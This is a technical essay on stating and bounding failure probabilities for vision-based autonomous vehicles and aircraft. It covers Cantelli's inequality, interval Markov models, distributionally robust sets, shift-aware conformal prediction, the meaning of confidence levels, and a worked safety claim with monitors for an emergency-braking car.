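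Suppose engineers trust the mean and the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality gives the best possible bound. Let X be the error, m its mean, s its standard deviation and k the margin above the mean. For any number u of zero or more, an error that exceeds the mean by at least k also makes (X − m + u)² at least (k + u)². The probability of such an error is therefore at most the average of (X − m + u)² divided by (k + u)², which is

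(s² + u²) / (k + u)².

The smallest value of this expression, at u = s²/k, is

P(X − m ≥ k) ≤ s² / (s² + k²).

For the braking car, k is 3.09 × s, so the bound is 1 / (1 + 3.09²), or about 9.5%. This is 95 times the intended 1 in 1,000.

One error distribution reaches the bound exactly, that of a camera whose estimate is 0.93 metres too long in 9.5% of approaches and 0.10 metres too short in the rest. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3 metres, so any calculation that uses only these two numbers gives the same result for this camera as for the one the designers had in mind.

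Such a camera is implausible. Under the mild assumption that the error distribution has a single peak, a sharper version of the inequality reduces the bound to four ninths of its value, or 4.2%. But if the standard deviation could be as high as 0.4 metres, Cantelli's bound for the same margin rises to about 16%.

The cost of ignoring the shape grows quickly as the threshold gets stricter.

| Permitted failure probability | Margin if errors are normal | Margin from Cantelli's inequality |
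|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.38 m | 0.90 m |
| 1 in 100 | 0.70 m | 2.98 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93 m | 9.48 m |

### Markov models with ranges instead of probabilities

The taxiing aircraft's failure probability came from a Markov chain whose transition probabilities were proportions of test images. Engineers can instead give each transition probability a range. Suppose a system fails 19 times in 100,000 test steps. The exact 95% confidence interval for its failure probability is roughly 1 to 3 in 10,000 per step. If the per-step probability is q, the probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 9.5% at the lower end of the interval and 26% at the upper end. If the requirement allows a failure probability of up to 20%, this range is too wide to show whether the system meets it.

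*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) surveys models of this type. An interval Markov chain has a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition, and an interval Markov decision process also has a controller that chooses actions. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can analyse both. They work backwards from the last step, and at each state they give as much probability as the limits allow to the most dangerous next states.

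For example, suppose that at the next step an aircraft can fail, move to the edge of the taxiway, or stay near the centre. It would later fail with probability 0.3 from the edge and 0.02 from the centre.

| Next state | Permitted range | Chance of failure from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Edge | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Centre | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

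The lower limits add up to 0.86, which leaves 0.14 to distribute. Of this, 0.02 goes to failure, 0.10 to the edge and the remaining 0.02 to the centre. The worst-case failure probability is 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.77 × 0.02, or about 10.5%. With the probabilities 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83, which lie inside the ranges, it would be about 8.2%. The calculation needs only a sort and a sum for each state, so it takes little more computation than an ordinary analysis.

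An engineer using such a model must decide whether the true probability may change between steps. Under static semantics, one unknown value applies throughout, as with a camera whose error rate nobody has measured precisely. Under dynamic semantics, the value can change within its range at every step, for instance as the light varies. Researchers imagine an opponent, called "nature", choosing the values.

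For the range of 1 to 3 in 10,000, both readings give 26%, since 3 in 10,000 is the worst choice at every step. According to Suilen and colleagues, Iyengar proved that the two readings also agree for long-run rewards in larger models, provided that the choice of probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Other researchers proved the same for the probability of ever reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. Over a fixed number of steps, the two readings can give different results, because the worst value may depend on how many steps remain.

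The dynamic reading also covers some dependence between steps. The 26% bound holds for any system whose chance of failing at the next step, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 3 in 10,000. It does not cover the braking car's camera if misreads persist from frame to frame, because the chance of another bad frame after a bad one is then 0.95. In that case the model needs a separate state for "the last frame was bad", with its own range.

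The bound can be too cautious if the model allows error probabilities to be chosen independently in each state, a property called rectangularity. Suppose a camera makes an aircraft steer wrongly in 20% of steps. Depending on the camera's bias, the aircraft wrongly moves left in 5% to 15% of steps, and the rest of the 20% are wrong moves to the right. The aircraft fails after two wrong moves to the same side. With a constant bias, the probability of failure in two steps is at most 0.15² + 0.05², or 2.5%. A rectangular model allows the bias to point left whenever the aircraft is on the left and right whenever it is on the right, which raises the bound to 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%.

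*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) confirms that dropping rectangularity makes results less conservative but harder to compute. In Suilen and colleagues' table for discounted rewards, evaluating a fixed controller takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets and is NP-hard without rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction based on convex optimisation and game theory, shows that the sets for which step-by-step calculation works whatever the rewards, starting point and discount factor are exactly the rectangular ones.

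A designer can avoid the problem if they know that one of a few models applies for the whole run. If the controller is fixed, a program can analyse each model separately and report the highest failure probability. Watson and colleagues' separate chains for bright and dark taxiways allow this analysis.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses interval models for learned perception and adapts the final guarantee to test-time conditions, including ones that differ from the original data. The researchers tested the method on a synthetic Markov chain and on mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

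### Sets of distributions around the data

A distributionally robust chance constraint applies the same idea to a continuous quantity such as a distance error. It requires the ordinary chance constraint P(error ≤ margin) ≥ p to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set. A moment set is an ambiguity set that contains every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, and Cantelli's inequality gives its margin. Collecting more data does not shrink a moment set, because even exact values of the mean and standard deviation do not determine the distribution's shape.

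A Wasserstein set contains every distribution close to the measured one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The error distribution moves by 1 centimetre if every estimate gets 1 centimetre longer, and also if 1 estimate in 1,000 gets 10 metres longer and the others stay the same. These sets are so demanding at strict thresholds because they can include distributions with rare, large errors like these 10-metre ones.

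To find the worst distribution in the set, a program sorts the measured errors by how far they are from causing a failure, then moves the nearest ones into failure until it has used up the permitted total distance. For the braking car with normally distributed errors and a radius of 1 millimetre, this moves every error larger than 0.72 metres past the 0.93-metre margin, which raises the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.84%. With a radius of 1 centimetre, it rises to 3.7%.

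The margin that meets a permitted failure probability δ for the whole set is approximately

margin = (average error in the worst δ of approaches) + radius / δ.

For δ = 1 in 1,000, the first term is about 1.01 metres, and each millimetre of radius adds another metre. Raising δ to 1 in 100 reduces the first term to 0.80 metres and the amount added per millimetre to 10 centimetres.

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, give a formula for a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence:

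radius = g + φ × √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

Here N is the number of independent measurements, φ is the distance between the two most extreme possible errors, and β is the permitted chance that this term is too small. The term g bounds the average distance between the measured and the true distribution, and also shrinks as N grows. If the camera is never more than 2 metres off in either direction, φ is 4 metres. With a million measurements and β = 0.001, the second term alone is 7.4 millimetres, which requires a margin of more than 8 metres for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. With 100 million measurements, the term is 0.74 millimetres and the margin is about 1.75 metres. But a designer who knows that the error never exceeds 2 metres can use a 2-metre margin without any data.

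The formula also needs a finite φ, so it gives no radius for a normal distribution, which has no largest error. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) extends the approach to errors without a known limit and to nonlinear systems.

### A planning experiment with 100 million samples

Gracia and colleagues tested their sets on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal between obstacles. They used 100 million sample runs to compute a Wasserstein set for the robot's position at each time step. They give the safety threshold as 0.01, presumably the permitted probability of a collision. The constraint applies at each step separately, while the 99.9% confidence in the sets covers the whole run.

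The researchers compared their planner with two earlier ones that use moment sets and are given the true mean and covariance of the noise. They measured conservatism by how often each planner found a path within 300 seconds, over 100 attempts per problem, because a planner that overestimates the risk finds no way through a narrow passage. The table shows the better of the two moment planners and the best overall version of the new one.

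| Problem | Moment set | Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, random obstacles | 25% | 81% |
| Normal noise, passage of width 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Normal noise, passage of width 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Normal noise, passage of width 0.18 | 0% | 97% |
| Other noise, random obstacles | 9% | 76% |
| Other noise, passage of width 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Other noise, passage of width 0.3 | 0% | 33% |

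To measure coverage, they simulated the paths that the planner had found, and between 99% and 100% of the runs succeeded. In a second test, with an eight-dimensional drone model and a threshold printed as 0.02, 100% of the runs succeeded. The guarantee therefore held, and fewer runs failed than it allowed.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the choice of set. One of the earlier planners divides the permitted risk equally among the obstacles, however far away they are, which would make it cautious with any set. The moment planners were also faster. When they found a path through a passage, they usually finished in under a second, while the version of the new planner in the table took 3 to 91 seconds on average. A simplified version was just as fast as the moment planners but failed in the narrowest passages.

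The success rates were measured under the same noise distribution as the 100 million samples. They show that the set allows correctly for limited data and an unknown shape, but they were not measured under changed conditions.

### When the deployed distribution differs

Total variation measures how far two distributions are apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If the conditions on the road differ from the test conditions by a total variation of d, then by this definition

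P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in the test) + d.

The bound depends on the new conditions only through d, so it applies equally to rain, new cities and scratched lenses. But d is added to the failure probability, so a strict threshold requires a small d. With d = 0.01, a car that fails in 1 of 1,000 test approaches could fail in up to 1.1% of approaches on the road, and one that fails in 1 of 10,000 could fail in up to 1.01%, so a tenfold improvement in the test barely changes the guarantee. To support a threshold of 1 in 10,000, d has to be smaller than 1 in 10,000.

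The bound assumes that every approach affected by the change ends in failure, which is usually far too pessimistic. The car in the earlier example fails in 1 approach out of 100 in low sun and 1 out of 100,000 otherwise. If the share of low sun rises from 0.5% to 2%, the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.015, and the bound on the failure probability is about 1.5%. The true probability is 21 in 100,000, about 70 times lower.

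Engineers can get a much tighter bound if they know what changed. If no situation becomes more than r times as common as it was in the test, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of r. Low sun became four times as common, so the bound is 4 × 6 in 100,000, or 24 in 100,000. This bound can support a strict threshold because it multiplies a small failure probability instead of adding to it. It fails if the road contains a situation that the test never included, such as snow, because r is then infinite.

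The total variation is also hard to measure. Estimating the probability of a single event with a standard error of 0.001 may take 250,000 observations from the road. Showing at 95% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 approach out of 1,000 takes 2,995 approaches without a failure. Anyone with enough road data to establish that d is below 0.001 could therefore test the requirement directly.

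In a Markov model, the shift can apply at every step. Suilen and colleagues describe models that allow a fixed error in each row of transition probabilities. If a system fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per step and each row may shift by a total variation of 2 in 10,000, the worst-case failure probability is again 3 in 10,000 per step, or 26% over 1,000 steps.

### Conformal bounds that allow for a shift

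The conformal prediction described in the last section needs calibration runs from the same distribution as the new run. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that stays valid as long as the two distributions differ by no more than a stated amount. Its theorem covers f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes total variation.

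For total variation, the result is simple. To get a miss rate of δ despite a shift of d, testers calibrate as if they wanted a miss rate of δ − d. They take the score at position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + d)⌉

in the sorted list of K calibration scores. For a miss rate of 1%, the table shows what happens as the permitted shift grows.

| Permitted shift | Position among 999 scores | Fewest runs that give any bound |
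|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 99 |
| 0.005 | 995 | 199 |
| 0.009 | 999, the worst run | 999 |
| 0.01 | none | no number is enough |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the bound becomes infinite once the shift reaches the permitted miss rate. The total-variation bound has the same limit.

In the first example, a predictor forecasts the height of a simulated F-16, which has to stay above 60 feet. The random noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. The bound was supposed to hold in 80% of runs. Over 50 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of this target, while the version that allowed for a shift of 0.142 reached it.

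The second example is a simulated swarm of drones that fly between obstacles. Their target speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs, a change of less than 2%. For a requirement on one of five drones, the researchers estimated that this change shifted the distribution of scores by up to 0.172. With the shift included, the bound held on average in more than the required 80% of test runs. To do so, it had to cover about 97% of the calibration runs, so it predicted smaller safety margins than the ordinary method. The method could not have produced a bound for a permitted miss rate of 17% or less.

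They also compared three neural networks as predictors, with a target of 70% and an allowance of 0.217 for the shift. Each bound covers about 92% of runs when there is no shift, according to the formula.

| Predictor | Share of 100 shifted test runs in which the bound held |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 78% |
| Convolutional network | 69% |
| Transformer | 87% |

Each figure comes from a single experiment, and the gap between 69% and the 70% target could easily be due to chance. For the convolutional network, the shift caused a drop of about 23 percentage points, roughly the whole allowance. For the transformer, the drop was about 5 points, so most of the allowance was unnecessary. The transformer also made the least accurate predictions and had the most cautious bounds.

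Two other variants in the study give a separate bound for each predicate at each moment, so an operator can see what is likely to go wrong. Their bounds held in 100% of the test runs, against the same 70% target. In the F-16 example, these variants met their target even without allowing for the shift, because their bounds were already so conservative. They would rank highest in a test that measured only coverage.

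Zhao and colleagues estimated the size of the shift from the same pool of test runs they used to check the bound, and they say they did this for validation. An engineer who has to set the allowance before deployment does not have those runs.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the same kind of enlarged bound inside a controller. A safety override takes over if the worst predicted outcome violates the requirement, so a larger allowance causes more overrides, including unnecessary ones.

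Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, correct for one particular shift rather than allowing for any shift up to a given size. They estimate how much more or less common each kind of run is in deployment than in calibration, and weight the calibration runs accordingly. If low sun becomes four times as common, each low-sun run counts about four times as much. This avoids most of the pessimism of the total-variation bound, but it assumes that only the mix of situations has changed and that the estimated weights are right. Of 999 calibration runs, about five would be in low sun, and they would have to represent the 20 expected under the new mix.

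### How large to make the set

The table applies the sets to the braking car. The Wasserstein and total-variation sets are centred on the original normal distribution, whose standard deviation is 0.3 metres.

| Error distributions that the designers allow for | Highest failure probability with the 0.93 m margin | Margin needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 m | 0.1% | 0.93 m |
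| Normal, standard deviation up to 0.4 m | 1% | 1.24 m |
| Within a Wasserstein distance of 1 mm | 0.84% | about 2.0 m |
| Within a Wasserstein distance of 1 cm | 3.7% | about 11 m |
| Any shape with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 m | 9.5% | 9.5 m |
| Within a total variation of 0.01 | 1.1% | no margin is enough |
| Any distribution of errors up to 2 m | 100% | 2 m |

The last row is the worst-case contract. If the set contains every distribution of errors up to 2 metres, the highest failure probability is 100% for any margin below 2 metres and zero above it. The designers therefore need the same 2-metre margin whether they permit a failure probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

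The other sets approach this result as they grow. If the designers know the 2-metre limit and also use one of the larger sets, the margin falls to 2 metres in all three rows that otherwise require at least 9.5 metres or have no sufficient margin. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a set with a total variation of 0.001 or more requires the worst-case margin. A wide set without a limit on the error is worse than a worst-case contract because it needs a longer margin and still permits failures.

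Statistics can determine the size of a set only for errors that more data would remove. Gracia and colleagues compute the radius of their set from the number of samples, and note that, to their knowledge, every earlier planner of their type treated it as a setting to tune. But this radius covers only sampling error. A hundred million measurements on dry roads give a tiny radius, and the first rainy day can produce a distribution far outside the set. Zhao and colleagues write that the size of the shift is often not exactly known in practice and acts as a parameter of the method. Someone therefore has to choose it, and a manufacturer who wants a shorter margin has a reason to choose a small value.

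Engineers can base the allowance partly on past variation. If they measure the camera's error in ten cities and the standard deviations range from 0.27 to 0.36 metres, an allowance of 0.4 metres is defensible for an eleventh city of the same kind. It would be much harder to defend for a country with snow, because none of the ten measurements included snow.

Engineers can also start from the margin and work out how much change it tolerates. The 1.24-metre margin meets the 1-in-1,000 target for normal errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, it still meets the target if the estimates are on average up to 0.31 metres too long. A test team can measure both quantities on the road, so the manufacturer can check them in service and lengthen the margin before the camera's errors reach these limits.

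## Stating what the number means

Vin and colleagues' result for the emergency-braking car was, in round figures, "at least 94% safe with 99.8% confidence". A passenger might take this as the chance that the next drive will be safe, a regulator as a statement about the average drive, and an engineer as a measure of how sure the researchers are.

### Two percentages of different kinds

The 94% is a lower bound on the car's true success rate, which is the share of all drives the simulator could draw that satisfy the contract. Vin and colleagues define the 99.8%, like the 95% in the braking car's requirement, as how often the method gives a correct bound. Another eight hours of simulation might give a bound of 94.2% or 95.1%, even though the car's true success rate had not changed.

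The definition requires at least 99.8% of a method's bounds to be correct over repeated use, which does not make any particular bound 99.8% likely to be correct. For example, a method could ignore the car and, at random, report "at least 100% safe" in 0.2% of cases and "at least 0% safe" in the rest. At least 99.8% of its bounds would be correct, so it would meet the definition. But whenever it reported 100%, it would be wrong if the car could fail. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the test data, so its bounds are informative, but its 99.8% is also a rate over repeated use.

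Turning a confidence level into a probability for one car requires a prior, a probability assigned before the test. Suppose manufacturers submit only two types of car. A good car fails in 1 in a million approaches, and a bad one in slightly more than 1 in 10,000. The good car completes 29,956 approaches without a failure 97% of the time, and the bad one 5% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these percentages with the prior probability that a car is good to give the probability that a car that passed is good.

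| Good cars among those submitted | Good cars among those that pass | Chance that a car that passed fails its next approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 170,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 99.4% | 1 in 640,000 |

The test has the same 95% confidence level in every row.

Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.9999 × 0.95, or about 0.95. This would mean that the car fails in 1 approach out of 20, although it has just completed 29,956 in a row. The multiplication assumes that the car always fails if the bound is wrong, but a wrong bound may only mean that it fails in 2 approaches out of 10,000 instead of 1. If an assessor with a prior believes with probability 0.95 that the car meets the requirement, the product is a lower bound on her probability that the next approach succeeds. As the table shows, her probability is usually far higher.

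The word "confidence" can also mean a degree of belief. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for arguing that a system is safe, gives the example "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines" (0.999). The 95% expresses how sure the assessors are of the reliability figure. A test report should therefore state whether its confidence level means the rate at which the method gives correct bounds or a degree of belief.

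### Frequency, belief and interval

The 94% can also have different meanings. Suppose two cars each have a "0.99 probability" of stopping safely. The first car's camera is known to fail at random in 1 approach out of 100. The second car's camera either works every time or is miscalibrated and fails every time, and its engineers are 99% sure that it works.

| | Random failures | Possible miscalibration |
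|---|---|---|
| Long-run frequency of safe approaches | 0.99 | 1 or 0, nobody knows which |
| Degree of belief that the next approach is safe | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Interval that contains the frequency | 0.99 exactly | 0 to 1 |
| Chance of any failure in 100 approaches | 63% | 1% |
| Number of failures, if there are any | usually one or two | 100 |

The frequency describes the car and its surroundings, so testers can check it by counting. It is the natural reading of a requirement on a fleet. But the engineers of the second car have no frequency to write down until they have tested the camera.

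Reading the probability as a degree of belief always gives a number. Sadigh and Kapoor use this reading for PrSTL predicates, which they calculate from the system's belief about its surroundings. That belief combines randomness and ignorance in one distribution, so the two cars get the same probability. This is adequate for a single decision, since a passenger who rides once faces the same risk in either car. But a manufacturer with 10,000 copies of the second car faces a 1% chance that all of them fail on every approach.

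An interval keeps ignorance separate from randomness. The ambiguity sets of the last section do this with whole distributions. But the interval for the second car is 0 to 1 whether its engineers are 99% or 50% sure of the camera. Some methods keep part of the information about how sure they are. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes one that divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If these are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 respectively, the probability lies between 0.90 and 0.98.

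Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance also depends on the engineers' work. According to Khan and colleagues, uncertainty from changing weather is aleatoric where it reflects real variability, and epistemic where engineers have modelled or tested the weather poorly.

### Which approaches the average covers

Even a correct frequency is an average over some group of approaches. An approach behind a van on a wet January day counts among all approaches, but also among those behind vans, those in rain and those in January. Each group has its own failure rate. The problem of choosing which group to use is known as the reference-class problem, and it has no general solution.

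When engineers speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, as Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood adds that, at the time, nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The weighting methods in the last section now make this partly possible, provided that only the mix of situations changes.

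A pooled failure probability may not apply to any actual trip. For the taxiing aircraft, for example, the pooled figure was 0.307, but the probability was 0.030 on a bright taxiway and 0.551 on a dark one.

A fleet average can also hide a group of drivers with a much higher risk. Assume again that the braking car fails in 1 approach out of 100 in low sun and 1 out of 100,000 otherwise. For 99% of drivers, 0.3% of approaches happen in low sun. The other 1% commute along an east–west road, and 30% of their approaches happen in low sun. The fleet's failure probability is about 7 in 100,000, which meets the requirement. The commuters' failure probability is about 300 in 100,000, which is 30 times the permitted rate, and they have 43% of all the failures.

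A bound on the average failure rate also limits the failure rate of any group, to at most the overall bound divided by the group's share of approaches. With a bound of 1 in 10,000, a group with 1% of approaches can fail in at most 1 out of 100. For a group with 0.01% of approaches, the limit is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the failure rate for those drivers.

Smaller groups describe a trip better but need more tests. To show that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 in each of ten conditions, with 95% confidence in all ten statements together, testers need 99.5% confidence in each. That takes 5,296 failure-free approaches in each condition, or about 53,000 in total. The testers should choose the conditions before they see the results, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one that looks good or bad by chance.

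### Whether design faults have probabilities

Engineers disagree about whether design faults, such as a network's misreading of low sun, can have a probability. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Stricter levels require more work. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at SRI, counts 71 objectives for level A, the strictest, and 26 for level D. The standard requires independent checking for 33 of the 71.

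Daniels and Tudor defend this position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software does not corrode or wear out, so its reliability, in the mechanical engineer's sense, is either 1 or 0. They also object to the usual tests' assumption that every run has the same probability of success. Their example is a program that increments a counter, succeeds 65,535 times, and then is certain to fail when the counter overflows. By the formula from the section on testing, 65,535 successes would support a failure probability of at most 1 in 22,000 at 95% confidence.

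They also argue that running a million copies for an hour is different from running one copy for a million hours. The difference matters for cameras, because a million new cars that each drive for an hour provide a million hours of evidence, but none of it covers lenses scratched through use.

Littlewood answers that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when the failure happens. A program that fails on one input will always fail on it, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive, and that uncertainty is enough to require a probability. The braking car's fixed network, discussed at the start, has a failure probability for the same reason.

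The counter example does not refute this. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples violate the conditions for using the model. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say that an assessor makes "a textbook mistake" by testing a program that fails on 29 February without sampling all the dates on which it will run. Both replies are right about the mathematics, but an assessor cannot detect the counter from a record of 65,535 successes, and so has to inspect the design before trusting the statistics.

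Statistical testing has worked where its conditions are plausible. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, a modest requirement because the reactor had a separate hard-wired system as a backup. Demands on such a system are rare, so one outcome hardly affects the next. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met the requirement.

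Both sides agree that no test before service can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Daniels and Tudor rely instead on nearly 30 years of service in which DO-178C and its predecessor have been sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the flight record of some critical systems is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that appealing to it is itself a statistical argument, and an imprecise one. To complete the argument, someone would have to show that most systems achieved the target and that the standard was the reason, and then estimate the probability that the next aircraft type will achieve it too.

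In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest a different role for good practice. They treat careful development as evidence that a program has no faults at all, and call the chance of this its probability of perfection. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the braking controller is perfect, and it then completes 1,000 random approaches without a failure. If it does have a fault, the worst kind is one that causes a failure in about 1 approach out of 1,000, because a more frequent fault would probably have shown up and a rarer one would cause fewer failures. Such a fault has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test. The chance that the next approach fails is therefore at most about 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.001, or 4 in a million.

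The argument that the answer is "1 or 0" does not help with the camera network, which is certain to misjudge some images. The answer would be 0 for good and bad networks alike. Level-of-rigour standards can still govern the code that runs the network, but the only available measure of the network's misjudgements is a probability, which is better than no measure at thresholds that testers can reach.

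### Numbers for the whole argument

Some doubts cannot be expressed as frequencies. For example, a manufacturer's safety case, or assurance case, may include the claim that the simulator represents low sun realistically, and nobody can test this by sampling simulators at random. Littlewood and Strigini observe that doubts about the test equipment matter more now that fast computers have made long simulated tests feasible. If an assessor's doubt about the simulator is 5%, reducing the statistical doubt from 0.2% to 0.01% barely changes the total doubt.

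*Assurance 2.0* is one attempt to put numbers on doubts about a claim. In its latest version, described in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and search for facts that would defeat it. They then assign each claim a subjective probability and combine these probabilities from the evidence upwards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that randomness could stay inside the claim ("fails in at most 1 approach out of 10,000"), while the confidence in the claim reflects ignorance.

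They no longer recommend their earlier rules for general use. One rule multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100%. With 100 claims at 99% each, the first gives 37% confidence and the second gives 0%, however good the argument is. The new method depends on why a claim has several supports. If two different analyses check for the same fault, the second should raise confidence, whereas the old rules lowered it.

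Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined twelve earlier techniques of this kind. Most of the techniques came with only a worked example that gave a plausible answer, and only two had any empirical assessment. For nine of the twelve, Graydon and Holloway found cases that produced implausible answers. One technique, for example, takes a weighted average of confidence in a specification and confidence in a proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a completely wrong specification would score 50%. They conclude that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help justify putting a critical system into service. A calculated figure can also make a weak judgement look rigorous.

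Bloomfield and Rushby accept that false precision does harm. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in the cold. But words can mislead too, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby also state that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. This does not meet the demand for validation, because a method can avoid every known counterexample and still produce numbers unrelated to how often systems fail.

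The two positions are closer than they look. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers to supplement the logical assessment, by finding which doubt matters most and where more evidence is worth gathering. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise recommends the approach only where a rough analysis is enough, although it considered the sum-of-doubts version that its inventors have since largely abandoned. For the braking car, a 5% doubt about the simulator is a good reason to spend money on road measurements instead of more simulation, but a poor reason to print "94.8% confidence" on the certificate.

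### A completed statement for the braking car

A test that only just supports the requirement leaves no margin if operating conditions change. If 29,956 approaches without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and low sun later becomes more common, the claim may be false. A careful manufacturer therefore tests for half the permitted rate, which takes 59,914 approaches without a failure. The requirement then still holds if no situation becomes more than twice as common as in the test.

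| Item | Entry for the braking car (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Event | the gap falls to 2 metres or less before the car has stopped |
| Exposure | one approach to a stationary vehicle at up to 72 km/h |
| Distribution | the mix of roads, traffic, weather and light in a year of service, with low sun in 0.5% of approaches |
| Threshold | at most 1 failure in 10,000 approaches |
| Evidence | 59,914 independent simulated approaches, a number fixed in advance, with no failures |
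| Confidence | 95%, as the rate of correct bounds over repeated tests |
| Attempts | first version tested, no earlier failures discarded |
| Bound in the test mix | 1 in 20,000 overall, which implies at most 1 in 100 in low sun |

The bound also depends on assumptions that can stop being true after the car goes on sale. Each needs something that watches it.

| Assumption | Monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|
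| No situation is more than twice as common as in the test | fleet records of light, weather and road type at each approach | recalculate the bound if low sun exceeds 1% of approaches |
| The test mix included every kind of situation | a detector for unfamiliar images | slow down and warn the driver |
| The camera's errors on the road match those in the simulator | survey cars that also measure distance with a laser | suspend the claim if the errors are larger |
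| Full braking slows the car by at least 8 metres per second squared | an accelerometer reading at every full braking | send the car for service |
| The camera points where it did in the test | an alignment check at the start of every trip | switch the function off |

The survey cars are the weakest of these monitors. A thousand measured approaches would show whether the errors had become more scattered, but would probably miss a new kind of error that occurs once in 10,000 approaches.

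Other changes void the claim. Daniels and Tudor require developers to repeat the test after a change in software, hardware or pattern of use, unless they can justify keeping the old data. For the braking car, these changes include a new lens or image sensor, a different trigger distance, approaches above 72 km/h and sale in a country with snow.

Retraining also invalidates the claim, even if it was meant to remove a failure. Littlewood points out that fixing a fault may improve a program very little, and that a bad fix can make it worse without limit. In IBM data he reproduces, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A retrained network may also give different estimates for images it used to get right. The proof about the controller still holds because it covers only the controller's code, but all 59,914 approaches have to be run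 again.

A single failure on the road does not invalidate the claim, because the requirement permits some. A fleet of 1,500 cars with ten approaches each per year should have at most 1.5 failures a year on average. Five or more in one year would happen less than 2% of the time if the claim were true, so the manufacturer should state in advance that it will withdraw the claim if that happens.
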